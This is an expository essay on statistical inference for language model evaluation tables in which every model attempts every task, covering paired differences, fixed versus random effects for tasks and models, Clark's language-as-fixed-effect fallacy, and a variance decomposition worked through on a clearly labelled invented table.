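# Statistical inference for language model evaluations in which every model attempts every task

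## What a table of evaluation results contains

An evaluation of a language model consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's work on each. A task can be an exam question, a programming problem, or an assignment that the model carries out over many steps with the help of tools. Evaluators usually run several models on the same tasks, and often run each model twice, with and without a change such as a new prompt or a new scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions). The results form a table, and people cite averages from it to claim that one model is better than another or that a new scaffold adds some number of percentage points.

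The cells of such a table depend on each other. Cells in the same row share a task, and cells in the same column share a model. If a task happens to suit the new scaffold, for example, the scores in its row tend to go up. The textbook formula for the error of an average assumes independent observations, so an analyst who treats every cell as a separate observation will usually get an error margin that is too small. Most methods for handling such data come from ecologists, survey statisticians and social scientists, who have long worked with it.

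### Rows, columns and cells

With tasks as rows and models as columns, each cell holds the result of one model on one task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, calls this table a "response matrix" and puts the models in rows instead. The chapter lists a table of 134 systems by 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which systems must resolve real issues in Python projects, and one of 128 by 89 for Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Some tables have empty cells, such as the one for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Only 88.8% of its cells hold a result, because older models attempted earlier and smaller problem sets.

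On agent benchmarks, a column usually represents a model together with its scaffold, so a model run with two scaffolds has two columns.

A score can be binary, recording only success or failure, or graded, with values in between. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of engineering design tasks in physics, uses graded scores. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.653 with the Codex CLI scaffold and 0.596 with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap of 0.057 mixes the effect of the scaffold with random variation between runs.

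Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each cell. If a model succeeds in seven of ten attempts at a task, the cell holds 0.7. The ten attempts do not count as ten tasks, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against computing an error margin from all the answers pooled together. He first averages the answers to each question, then computes the margin from those averages.

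When evaluators test a change, every cell has two versions, treatment (with the change) and control (without it). Subtracting control from treatment for the same task and model gives a paired difference. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a large table of this sort to test the effect of giving agents "Skills", which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts for a kind of work. The table covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts at each version of a cell, or 9,396 runs in total. The average pass rate was 33.9% without Skills and 50.5% with them.

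### Crossed and nested factors

Statisticians call a classification such as "task" or "model" a factor, and the individual tasks or models its levels. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. A factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, illustrate the difference with birds. Each female stays in one woodland, so females are nested in woodlands. If researchers visit every woodland in each of five years, years and woodlands are crossed.

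Tasks and models are crossed when every model attempts every task. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) planned a three-way crossed design, with three attempts at every combination of 3 scaffolds, 5 models and 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant work. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, so the results table can have gaps even when the planned design is fully crossed.

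Because every model attempts every task, an analyst can split the variation in the table into parts. The table in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) has 96 cells, 12 tasks by 8 models, each the mean of three runs. Differences between tasks account for 60.5% of the variation and differences between models for 11.5%. The remaining 28.0% comes partly from some models doing better or worse on particular tasks than their averages predict, and partly from noise left in each cell after averaging three runs.

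Tasks are nested when each belongs to exactly one group. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from 12 code repositories. Tasks from one repository may resemble each other, in which case 40 tasks from two repositories provide less information than 40 tasks spread over all twelve. How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that members of a group have in common. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it from the public results of 129 systems and found a small median of 0.034. In GSM-Symbolic, which has many school maths problems made from each template by changing details, templates explain about three quarters of the variance, so a tenth variant of the same template adds very little information.

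Attempts are also nested, each inside a single cell, so repeating them measures only the variation within that cell. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) works through simulated data in which three models, under four prompts each, rate the appropriateness of language learners' responses. For each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the ratings agreed almost perfectly across five runs (a median of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). The largest source of error was disagreement among the three models about which responses were better, which more runs of a single model would not have revealed.

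### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value

Suppose someone could repeat an evaluation many times, each time with a fresh draw of tasks of the same kind. The average score would come out a little different each time. The standard error is the standard deviation of those averages, and the trick is to estimate it from the one evaluation that took place. For $n$ independent task scores $s_i$ with mean $\bar{s}$, Miller gives

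$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2},$$

which for pass/fail scores becomes, nearly exactly, $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. A model that solves 65.5% of 5,000 independent questions therefore has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. With many independent tasks, it is usually the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 64.2% to 66.8%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the long run of valid applications, not the chance that any single interval is right. The standard interval can contain the true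 value far less often than 95% of the time when tasks are not independent. Qiu drew 1,000 samples of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and checked whether the standard interval from each contained the score on the full pool. When the problems came from 100 different templates, 99% of the intervals did. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the intervals were about as wide, but the scores varied more than three times as much and only 51% of the intervals contained the full-pool score.

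A p-value is computed from a hypothesis, commonly the null hypothesis that a change has no effect, and a test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what the hypothesis predicts. Greenland and colleagues define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the hypothesis. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. A large p-value does not show that there is no effect, since the same data would usually fit many small effects just as well. A small p-value can also mean that some other assumption failed. In a table of evaluation results, the assumption most at risk is independence. An analyst who treats all the cells as independent observations can get a tiny p-value from a handful of unusual tasks.

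### Three questions to ask of the table

*Is model A better than model B?* This question takes two columns of the table. The two models act as treatment and control, and the conclusion applies only to them. The tasks are the replicates, since a different set of tasks might have favoured the other model. Miller recommends subtracting the scores task by task before computing any error, because a hard task lowers both models' scores and the subtraction removes much of that shared effect. In his example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third with no additional tasks.

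When the question is whether a treatment helps across models, both tasks and models supply repetition. The size of the error depends on whether the models are treated as a sample from a wider population or as the only models of interest. An average effect can hide cases where the treatment hurts. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) crossed three models with three scaffolds on the 87 SkillsBench tasks. Skills raised the pass rate in all nine combinations of model and scaffold, by between 4.60 and 19.54 points, but on 32 of the tasks they helped in some combinations and hurt in others. A scaffold can also be the treatment, as in Starace's study, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold for a single model reached 28 points.

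When a table ranks many models, their order depends partly on which tasks were chosen. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a table of 173 models by 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which two models tied for first at 79.2%. The study redrew the tasks at random thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. It found a leading group of thirteen models that the data could not put in order. The top score is also probably too high, by an estimated 0.9 points, because a model reaches first place partly by luck.

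Someone who ranks models must also decide what to count as the unit of repetition. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when every combination of question and wording counted as a separate unit, but several could share a rank when the subjects were the units. The two analyses gave the same average differences between models and differed only in the estimated uncertainty of those differences.

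The reliability of a ranking also depends on whether "model" means a complete system or only the underlying model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well the order of an agent leaderboard would hold under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, the estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks. For the underlying models, with the scaffold treated as variable, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The same results can therefore be good evidence about which product to buy even when they are weak evidence about which model is more capable.

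### An invented table

The table below is made up and small enough to check by hand. Four models, M1 to M4, attempt eight tasks, T1 to T8. Each model tries each task ten times with an old scaffold (control) and ten times with a new one (treatment), for a total of 640 runs. Each entry is the number of successes under treatment minus the number under control. If M3 solves T1 twice with the old scaffold and nine times with the new one, the entry is 7. A negative entry means the model did worse on that task with the new scaffold.

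| Task | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Task mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| T2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| T3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| T4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| T5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T6 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| T7 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| T8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model mean | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.375 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The grand mean is 1.25 extra successes in ten, or 12.5 percentage points. The result looks very solid when read by columns, because all four models improved by nearly the same amount, between 11.25 and 13.75 points.

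The rows look quite different. The 32 entries add up to 40, with 24 from T1 and 16 from T2. Over the other six tasks, the gains and losses cancel. M1 and M4 have no net change, M2 has a net loss of one success, and M3 has a net gain of one. The four models agree so closely because all four attempted T1 and T2.

In published tables, too, a few tasks can supply much of the average gain, though the pattern is less sharp than in the invented table. There, three tasks improve on average, one gets worse, and four show no average change. In SkillsBench, all 18 columns improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, but 13 of the 87 tasks got worse on average. The ten tasks that gained most rose by a mean of 67 points and account for nearly half of the benchmark's net gain.

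## Which tasks and models the conclusion is about

The average gain in the invented table is 12.5 percentage points. This number can describe the eight tasks and four models in the table, or it can be a forecast for untested tasks and models. The average is the same in both cases, but the error margin differs. If evaluators don't state which they mean, readers have to guess how wide the margin should be.

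### Four quantities behind one average

Let $\delta(t,m)$ be the true effect of the treatment on task $t$ and model $m$, defined as the model's average score over infinitely many attempts with the treatment minus its average without it. Each cell of the table holds a noisy measurement of one such effect. Write $t_1,\dots,t_I$ for the tasks in the table and $m_1,\dots,m_J$ for the models, and let $T$ and $M$ be a task and a model drawn at random from wider populations. "Average effect" can then mean any of four quantities.

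| Did the treatment help on… | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|
| these tasks, with these models | $\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_i\sum_j \delta(t_i,m_j)$ |
| new tasks, with these models | $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \mathbb{E}_T[\delta(T,m_j)]$ |
| these tasks, with new models | $\frac{1}{I}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_M[\delta(t_i,M)]$ |
| new tasks, with new models | $\mathbb{E}_{T,M}[\delta(T,M)]$ |

The grand mean of 1.25 extra successes in ten is the natural estimate of all four quantities. Leaving out one row or column at a time gives a rough idea of how much the average depends on each model or task. Without M2 the average rises to 1.29, and without M3 it falls to 1.21, so no single model matters much. Without T1 it falls to 0.57, and without T6 it rises to 1.57. If the question is only about these tasks and models, these shifts don't matter, and the only source of error is chance in the 640 runs.

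The quantity to estimate depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that has settled on its models and wants to automate a fixed list of recurring jobs can evaluate those models on exactly those jobs, so it doesn't need to generalise. A developer who publishes a scaffold for general use makes a claim about new tasks and probably about new models too. Husek and Sirotnik (1967) drew the same distinction for educational tests in *Item Sampling in Educational Research*, which covers the cases where an analyst samples examinees, test items or both.

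### The sharp null and the average null

"The treatment has no effect" can also mean more than one thing. The sharp null is the hypothesis that the treatment changes nothing in any cell. Exactly, if $Y_{ij}(1)$ and $Y_{ij}(0)$ are the scores of model $m_j$ on task $t_i$ with and without the treatment,

$$Y_{ij}(1)\ \text{and}\ Y_{ij}(0)\ \text{have the same distribution for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

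For the invented table this amounts to 32 separate statements, and one false statement is enough to sink the hypothesis. The average null makes a single statement. Over a population of tasks, with the models held fixed, it is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \mathbb{E}_T[\delta(T,m_j)] = 0,$$

and an analyst who wants to generalise over models writes the same equation with the expectation over $M$. Gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others.

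In the invented table, T1 alone is enough to reject the sharp null. The four models solved T1 in 24 more of their 40 attempts with the new scaffold than with the old one, and the standard error of such a difference is at most about 4.5 successes. But the table does not rule out the average null over tasks. Suppose that one task in ten in the population gains five successes, as T1 and T2 roughly did, and each of the others loses a little over half a success. The average effect is then exactly zero, yet 19% of all samples of eight tasks would contain two or more of the tasks that gain.

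So a tiny p-value against the sharp null shows that the scaffold does something somewhere. It does not show that the scaffold helps on average, and it would be just as small if the scaffold did great harm to T1. (The two hypotheses also call for different permutation tests: reversing the signs of single cells tests the sharp null, while reversing whole rows together can, under further conditions, test the average null over tasks.)

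### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psycholinguists, who study experimentally how people process language, have also argued about this problem. Their experiments have the same crossed design as an evaluation, with participants in place of models and words or sentences in place of tasks. In 1973 Herbert Clark accused the field of a "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy": researchers tested a handful of words, used statistics that allowed only for variation between participants, and drew conclusions about language in general. According to Meuffels and van den Bergh (2005), Clark said that almost every researcher in the field had done this.

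Clark illustrated the mistake with a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman from 1964. Suppose that people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same words, because some words are easier than others, but neither result holds for nouns and verbs in general. Recruiting more participants makes the problem worse, because each experimenter becomes surer of a difference between two particular lists.

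The usual statistics of the time were two F ratios, each of which is the squared average effect divided by its squared standard error. $F_1$ takes the standard error from the spread between participants and $F_2$ takes it from the spread between words. Clark proposed a combined statistic,

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2},$$

which amounts to adding the two squared standard errors. In the invented table, with models as the participants, $F_1$ is 600 and $F_2$ is 2.1. The 5% threshold is about 10 for four models and 5.6 for eight tasks, so the scaffold passes the first test spectacularly and fails the second. $\min F'$ is 2.1 as well, because the tasks supply practically all of the error.

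Instead of using Clark's $\min F'$, many psycholinguists accepted a result if $F_1$ and $F_2$ were both significant. This rule is too lenient. With plenty of participants and words, the threshold is about 3.8, so two ratios of 5 both pass even though $\min F'$ is only 2.5. The false-positive rate from using a single ratio depends on how much the words vary. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and found that, in extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone produced false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. They also found that $\min F'$ is very conservative when words differ little, partly because each of the two squared errors already includes the ordinary measurement noise, so their sum counts it twice.

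Other researchers defended treating items as fixed. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, agreed that the double test is biased but argued that the right analysis depends on the design. If researchers match the words in the two conditions carefully, or show every word in both conditions to different participants, differences in word difficulty no longer bias the comparison and $F_1$ is enough. Language model evaluations have this protection because the same tasks appear under treatment and control. But it doesn't cover tasks that respond differently to the treatment, which is the problem with T1 and T2. Raaijmakers returned to the case where only some items show the effect in *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003).

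A simpler defence is that a researcher may only want to talk about the items at hand. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a statistics blog post, says that treating items as fixed "is not always an error". Meuffels and van den Bergh, who side with Clark, also say that the choice between fixed and random depends on the purpose of the study, so the same column of data can be either. In their example, a school compares two ways of teaching writing. The teachers are a random factor if the school cares only about the methods, but a researcher who thinks that inspiring teachers matter more than methods would make the type of teacher a fixed factor.

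### Rewording a question to GPT-4

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, applied Clark's criticism to claims about GPT-4's abilities. They gave the model simple problems with one correct answer, such as counting, sorting and long multiplication. For the counting problem, GPT-4 had to report how often one word occurred in a random list made up of two words. The researchers varied the length of the list, the pair of words, how common the counted word was, and whether the question came before or after the list. They tested each condition on 500 new lists and collected about 37,000 answers across all the problems.

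When the question came before a 20-word list of mangos and peaches, GPT-4 counted "mango" correctly 48.2% of the time. The usual error margin for 500 trials is about 4.4 points. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead, and to 30.8% when mangos made up 70% of the list instead of half. It rose to 76.2% when the list came before the question. Other effects were hard to predict. Attaching a person's name to each number raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of 11 numbers from 68.4% to 89.6%, but lowered its accuracy at sorting them from 94.9% to 52.0%. It multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one correctly in 80% of trials, but in only 69% when the two-digit number came first.

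The lists in this study are a random sample from a known population, the $2^{20}$ possible lists of 20 words drawn from two. The standard interval is therefore valid for "lists of 20 mangos and peaches, asked about in this wording". For "counting" in general, it gives only a lower bound on the error, as Ball and colleagues stress, because the study could also have used a different word pair or wording. The results also bear on new models. On lists of 15 words, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 started almost level, at 61.8% and 61.2%. Putting the list first raised GPT-4 to 88.6%, while GPT-3.5 fell to 55.6%, a drop that could be chance.

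The size of these effects is probably out of date. The models are old, the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers note that counting and sorting may be unusually hard for this kind of model. The logical point does not depend on the size of the effects, and it means evaluators have to vary whatever they want to generalise over. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many rewordings automatically and estimating the variance between them.

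### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since named two of the four questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all potential questions similar to those. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the model answers question $t$ correctly, the first is the average of $p(t_i)$ over the benchmark's questions and the second is $\mathbb{E}_T[p(T)]$. Both concern one named model, so generalized accuracy covers more questions but not more models.

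Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). They compared three ways of computing an interval. The simple average comes with the textbook standard error for independent questions. The "regression-free" method also works with averages, but takes account of repeated trials on each question and of which accuracy the evaluator wants. The third is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates an ability for each model along with a random difficulty for each question. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, gives the comparison for GPQA-Diamond:

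| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | much too wide | valid, the widest |
| Regression-free | valid | valid, narrower with more trials per question |
| GLMM | not compared | the narrowest, with more assumptions |

The accuracy estimates were similar throughout. The simple average can give too large a standard error for benchmark accuracy. Suppose a model always solves 50 questions of a 100-question benchmark and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% on every repetition, with no error. The simple average still gives a standard error of 5 points because it treats the 100 questions as a sample from a larger pool, which is right for generalized accuracy but not for benchmark accuracy. As NIST points out, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.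 A leaderboard can then correctly show which model did better on its questions but give only weak evidence about which would do better on new ones.

The GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", had nearly the same average score of about 83%. On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent from one trial to the next, but their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator who cares about generalized accuracy on the penguin task would therefore do better to write new questions than to repeat old ones. The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. NIST claims this precision only for statistical models that are "well specified", and the method offers some ways of checking that.

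### Can models count as a sample?

NIST's distinction concerns questions. Some analysts go further and treat the models as random too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who read an evaluation of a scaffold want to know about models outside the table, such as next year's.
2. The effect of the scaffold differs from model to model.
3. The models in the table relate to those outside it as a random sample relates to its population.
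4. Therefore the spread of effects among the tested models estimates the spread outside, and the error margin of the average should include it.

Some readers want conclusions about other models, but a buyer choosing between two products does not. The uneven gains in SkillsBench support the claim that effects differ, but the comparison with a random sample is weak.

Evaluators usually choose models that are well known, cheap or supported by their scaffold, rather than sampling them at random. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) justify treating words and sentences as random on the ground that there are too many possible sentences to list, but the important language models are few enough to list. Models are also related to one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using 349 models from one leaderboard,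 71 from another and 20 that rated résumés. Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Two versions of Meta's Llama, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Errors were more correlated among accurate models than among weak ones, which is a problem for evaluations that test only the leading models.

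A standard formula converts such correlation into a number of independent models. If $k$ models have an average pairwise correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, which makes the nine worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With five models that sorted software packages, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) arrived at a correlation of about 0.52 and 1.6 independent evaluations. There are also signs that models from rival companies share mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence,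 but only 12 questions were involved and the pattern could be chance.

These numbers describe errors, not treatment effects, and two models that fail the same questions could still respond differently to a new scaffold. On many SkillsBench tasks, for example, Skills helped some agents and hurt others. The relevant correlation is between the models' columns of paired differences. It averages 0.87 in the invented table, so for a conclusion about new tasks the four models provide about as much information as 1.1 independent models.

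Shared responses to tasks and similarity within families also cause different problems. If every model gains on T1, the remedy is more tasks, and an analysis that treats tasks as random already allows for such shared gains. If three of four models come from one company, their average effects may be close together for that reason alone, and the spread between them will then understate how much the effect varies elsewhere. No formula can correct this, because the table does not contain that variation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows a related problem in measuring correlation between models. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they did not appear correlated, because there was nothing to compare them with. The correlation appeared as the researchers added more varied models.

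But a random effect for models can simply describe how much a treatment effect varies among them. The standard deviation of effects across the 18 columns of SkillsBench is informative even if nobody drew the columns at random. Treating the models as fixed also leaves open which population the average describes. *missed fixed effects plural* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relays a defence from research synthesis that fixed-effect averages do estimate the average of some population, though not necessarily one of interest. The same applies to an average over four hand-picked models.

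I think the reply succeeds for description. But getting from "the effect varied this much" to "the effect on the next model will fall in this range" still requires assuming that the next model resembles the tested ones. That assumption is doubtful because newer models differ from older ones in a consistent direction. *Research objectives*, a chapter of a statistics guide for linguists, calls inferences that rest on knowledge of the subject "extra-statistical", and a forecast for next year's models rests mostly on such knowledge. Having few models makes forecasting harder still. With four models, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the effect runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, even if their effects were a random sample from a normal distribution.

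For most evaluations, it is sensible to generalise over tasks, report the effect for each model by name, and give the spread between models as a descriptive statistic. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to state in advance how far they intend to generalise across models, versions and dates, which takes little effort.

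### Hand-picked tasks

Benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample either, since people write, collect and filter them. But the case for treating them as random is stronger than it is for models. Hardly anyone cares about a particular question for its own sake. A table with 87 or 500 tasks also gives a decent estimate of the spread between them. And the people who built a benchmark could usually build another by the same procedure, so "tasks of this kind" has a fairly concrete meaning.

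Ignoring the choice of tasks can greatly understate the uncertainty in a comparison. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) treat that choice as a source of sampling error one level above the choice of questions. They ran four models on the same question-answering test in a range of languages. For each model, the standard deviation of its scores between languages was between 5 and 12 points. Within a language, the uncertainty from the choice of questions and from random variation in the answers averaged at most 1.5 points. One model, Clarus-7B, beat another, TowerInstruct-7B, by 20 points in Hindi and lost to it by 6 in German. Both gaps are far larger than the error for a single language, so which of the two is better at multilingual question answering depends almost entirely on the languages included.

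Brain-imaging researchers encountered the same problem with the pictures and sounds they use as stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed experiments with the stimuli as a random factor and found much smaller standardized effects than the usual analysis had given. The paper notes that few researchers would compare five people with five other people if people vary a lot, yet many make that comparison with stimuli. The remedy is to add stimuli, because adding participants does not help, just as adding models would not fix the problem in the invented table.

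Treating tasks as fixed is appropriate when the list is complete, as with a company's recurring jobs, or when the tasks define the ability in question rather than just illustrate it. *The Messages Replication Factor*, a paper from communication research, bases the choice between fixed and random on how the concrete messages in an experiment relate to the abstract contrast they represent. A test of whether an agent can operate a particular accounting program may cover every function of the program, but no test can cover everything that "coding ability" includes.

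A random effect for tasks cannot correct for a biased choice of tasks. Suppose the developers of a scaffold tried it on 200 tasks and kept the 50 that seemed to "exercise" it. Those 50 may vary a great deal, and an analysis that allows for this will produce a suitably wide interval, but one centred on the wrong number.

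## Where the uncertainty of an average effect comes from

An estimated average effect can differ from the true one because the evaluators happened to draw tasks or models that suit the treatment, or because some cells came out high or low by chance. Adding tasks reduces one part of this error and adding models reduces another, so which helps more depends on the size of each part.

### The variance formula

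Write $d_{ij}$ for the paired difference on task $i$ and model $j$. In the invented table, the cell for T1 and M3 is $d_{13}=7$. Each difference splits into four parts:

$$d_{ij}=\beta+a_i+b_j+c_{ij}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the average effect over the populations of tasks and models. The average effect on task $i$ across models is $\beta + a_i$, and the average effect for model $j$ across tasks is $\beta + b_j$. The remainder, $c_{ij}$, includes run-to-run variation and any effect specific to model $j$ on task $i$. We assume that the $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_{ij}$ are independent draws with mean zero and variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$, but not that they are normally distributed.

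Now average the cells for $n$ tasks and $m$ models. $\beta$ is in every cell, so it passes through unchanged. Each $a_i$ occurs in $m$ of the $nm$ cells and therefore adds $a_i/n$ to the average. Each $b_j$ occurs in $n$ cells and adds $b_j/m$:

$$\bar d=\beta+\frac1n\sum_i a_i+\frac1m\sum_j b_j+\frac1{nm}\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}.$$

The variances of independent terms add, and a constant factor comes out squared. The $n$ task effects therefore contribute $n\cdot\sigma_a^2/n^2=\sigma_a^2/n$. The same step for the other two sums gives

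$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{nm},$$

and the standard error is the square root. The task term, $\sigma_a^2/n$, measures how much the average would move with another draw of tasks, and the model term, $\sigma_b^2/m$, does the same for models. The cell term is often small because its denominator is the number of cells.

Adding models does not reduce the task term, so as $m$ grows, the standard error approaches $\sigma_a/\sqrt n$. As $n$ grows with the same models, it approaches $\sigma_b/\sqrt m$. An analyst who makes no claim about new models drops the model term. For the invented table, rough estimates are 5.74 for $\sigma_a^2$, zero for $\sigma_b^2$ and 0.75 for $\sigma_c^2$. Such estimates usually come from fitting mixed-effects models. The standard error is then 0.86 extra successes in ten with four models, and it would still be 0.85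 with a thousand.

In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) proved a more general version that also covers tables with gaps, such as a table of film ratings in which each customer has rated only some of the films. With $N$ filled cells, the task term becomes $\nu\sigma_a^2/N$, where $\nu$ is the average, over all filled cells, of the number of filled cells in the same row. In a full table, $\nu=m$ and $N=nm$, so the term is again $\sigma_a^2/n$.

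### Three t-tests of the invented table

A t-test divides an average by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution when the standard error is estimated from few observations. The three tests below use the same average, 1.25, and differ only in what counts as one observation.

| One observation is | Number | Standard error | t | p | 95% interval, in points |
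|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cell | 32 | 0.43 | 2.90 | 0.007 | 3.7 to 21.3 |
| a task mean | 8 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 0.19 | −7.9 to 32.9 |
| a model mean | 4 | 0.051 | 24.5 | 0.00015 | 10.9 to 14.1 |

The test on 32 cells divides all the variation by 32, including the variation between tasks, although there were only eight tasks. Owen calculated that, on average, this understates the contribution of the rows by a factor of roughly $\nu$. In the invented table the factor is between four and five. In a set of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, it was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films.

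The test on task means suits a claim about new tasks. Each task mean contains its own $a_i$ and the average of four $c_{ij}$, so the variance between task means estimates $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2/m$. Dividing by $n$ gives the task term plus the cell term, which is the full error variance if the models are fixed. With a p-value of 0.19, an average gain this large could easily arise by chance in a sample of eight tasks.

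The test on model means produces by far the smallest p-value, and for a claim about new tasks it is the most misleading of the three. The mean for model $j$ is

$$\bar d_{\cdot j}=\beta+\bar a+b_j+\bar c_{\cdot j},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the eight task effects and $\bar c_{\cdot j}$ the average of the model's own leftovers. $\bar a$ is the same for all four models because they all attempted the same tasks. It therefore adds nothing to the spread between the model means, and a test based on that spread cannot detect it. The agreement of the models repeats a single draw of tasks four times. With eight other tasks, $\bar a$ would typically differ by about 0.85 from its population value, and all four model means would move with it. That is about 17 times the standard error of 0.051.

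The invented models agree more closely than real ones usually would. Chance variation in the cells would normally give the four model means a variance of about 0.1, but theirs is 0.01. With a variance of 0.1, $t$ would still be about 8 and $p$ about 0.004, so the problem does not depend on this unusually close agreement. The small standard error is right for a narrower claim, that other models like these four would gain about as much on these eight tasks.

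The tests on model means and task means are the psycholinguists' $F_1$ and $F_2$, since 600 and 2.1 are the squares of 24.5 and 1.45. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, suspect that many failed replications in psychology come from tests like the one on model means. For language models, Lin recommends analysing differences task by task, partly because the conclusion then depends on the independent tasks instead of on a few models.

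### What pairing removes

Task difficulty is often the largest source of variation in a table of scores, but the variance formula has no term for it because subtracting the control score from the treatment score cancels it. Suppose that a model's control score on a task is the sum of an overall average, the easiness of the task, the ability of the model, the fit between model and task, and luck. The treatment score has the same first four terms, plus the effect of the treatment and some new luck, so only the treatment effect and the difference in luck remain after subtraction. In Judd and colleagues' terms, the random intercepts drop out and the random slopes, $a_i$ and $b_j$, stay.

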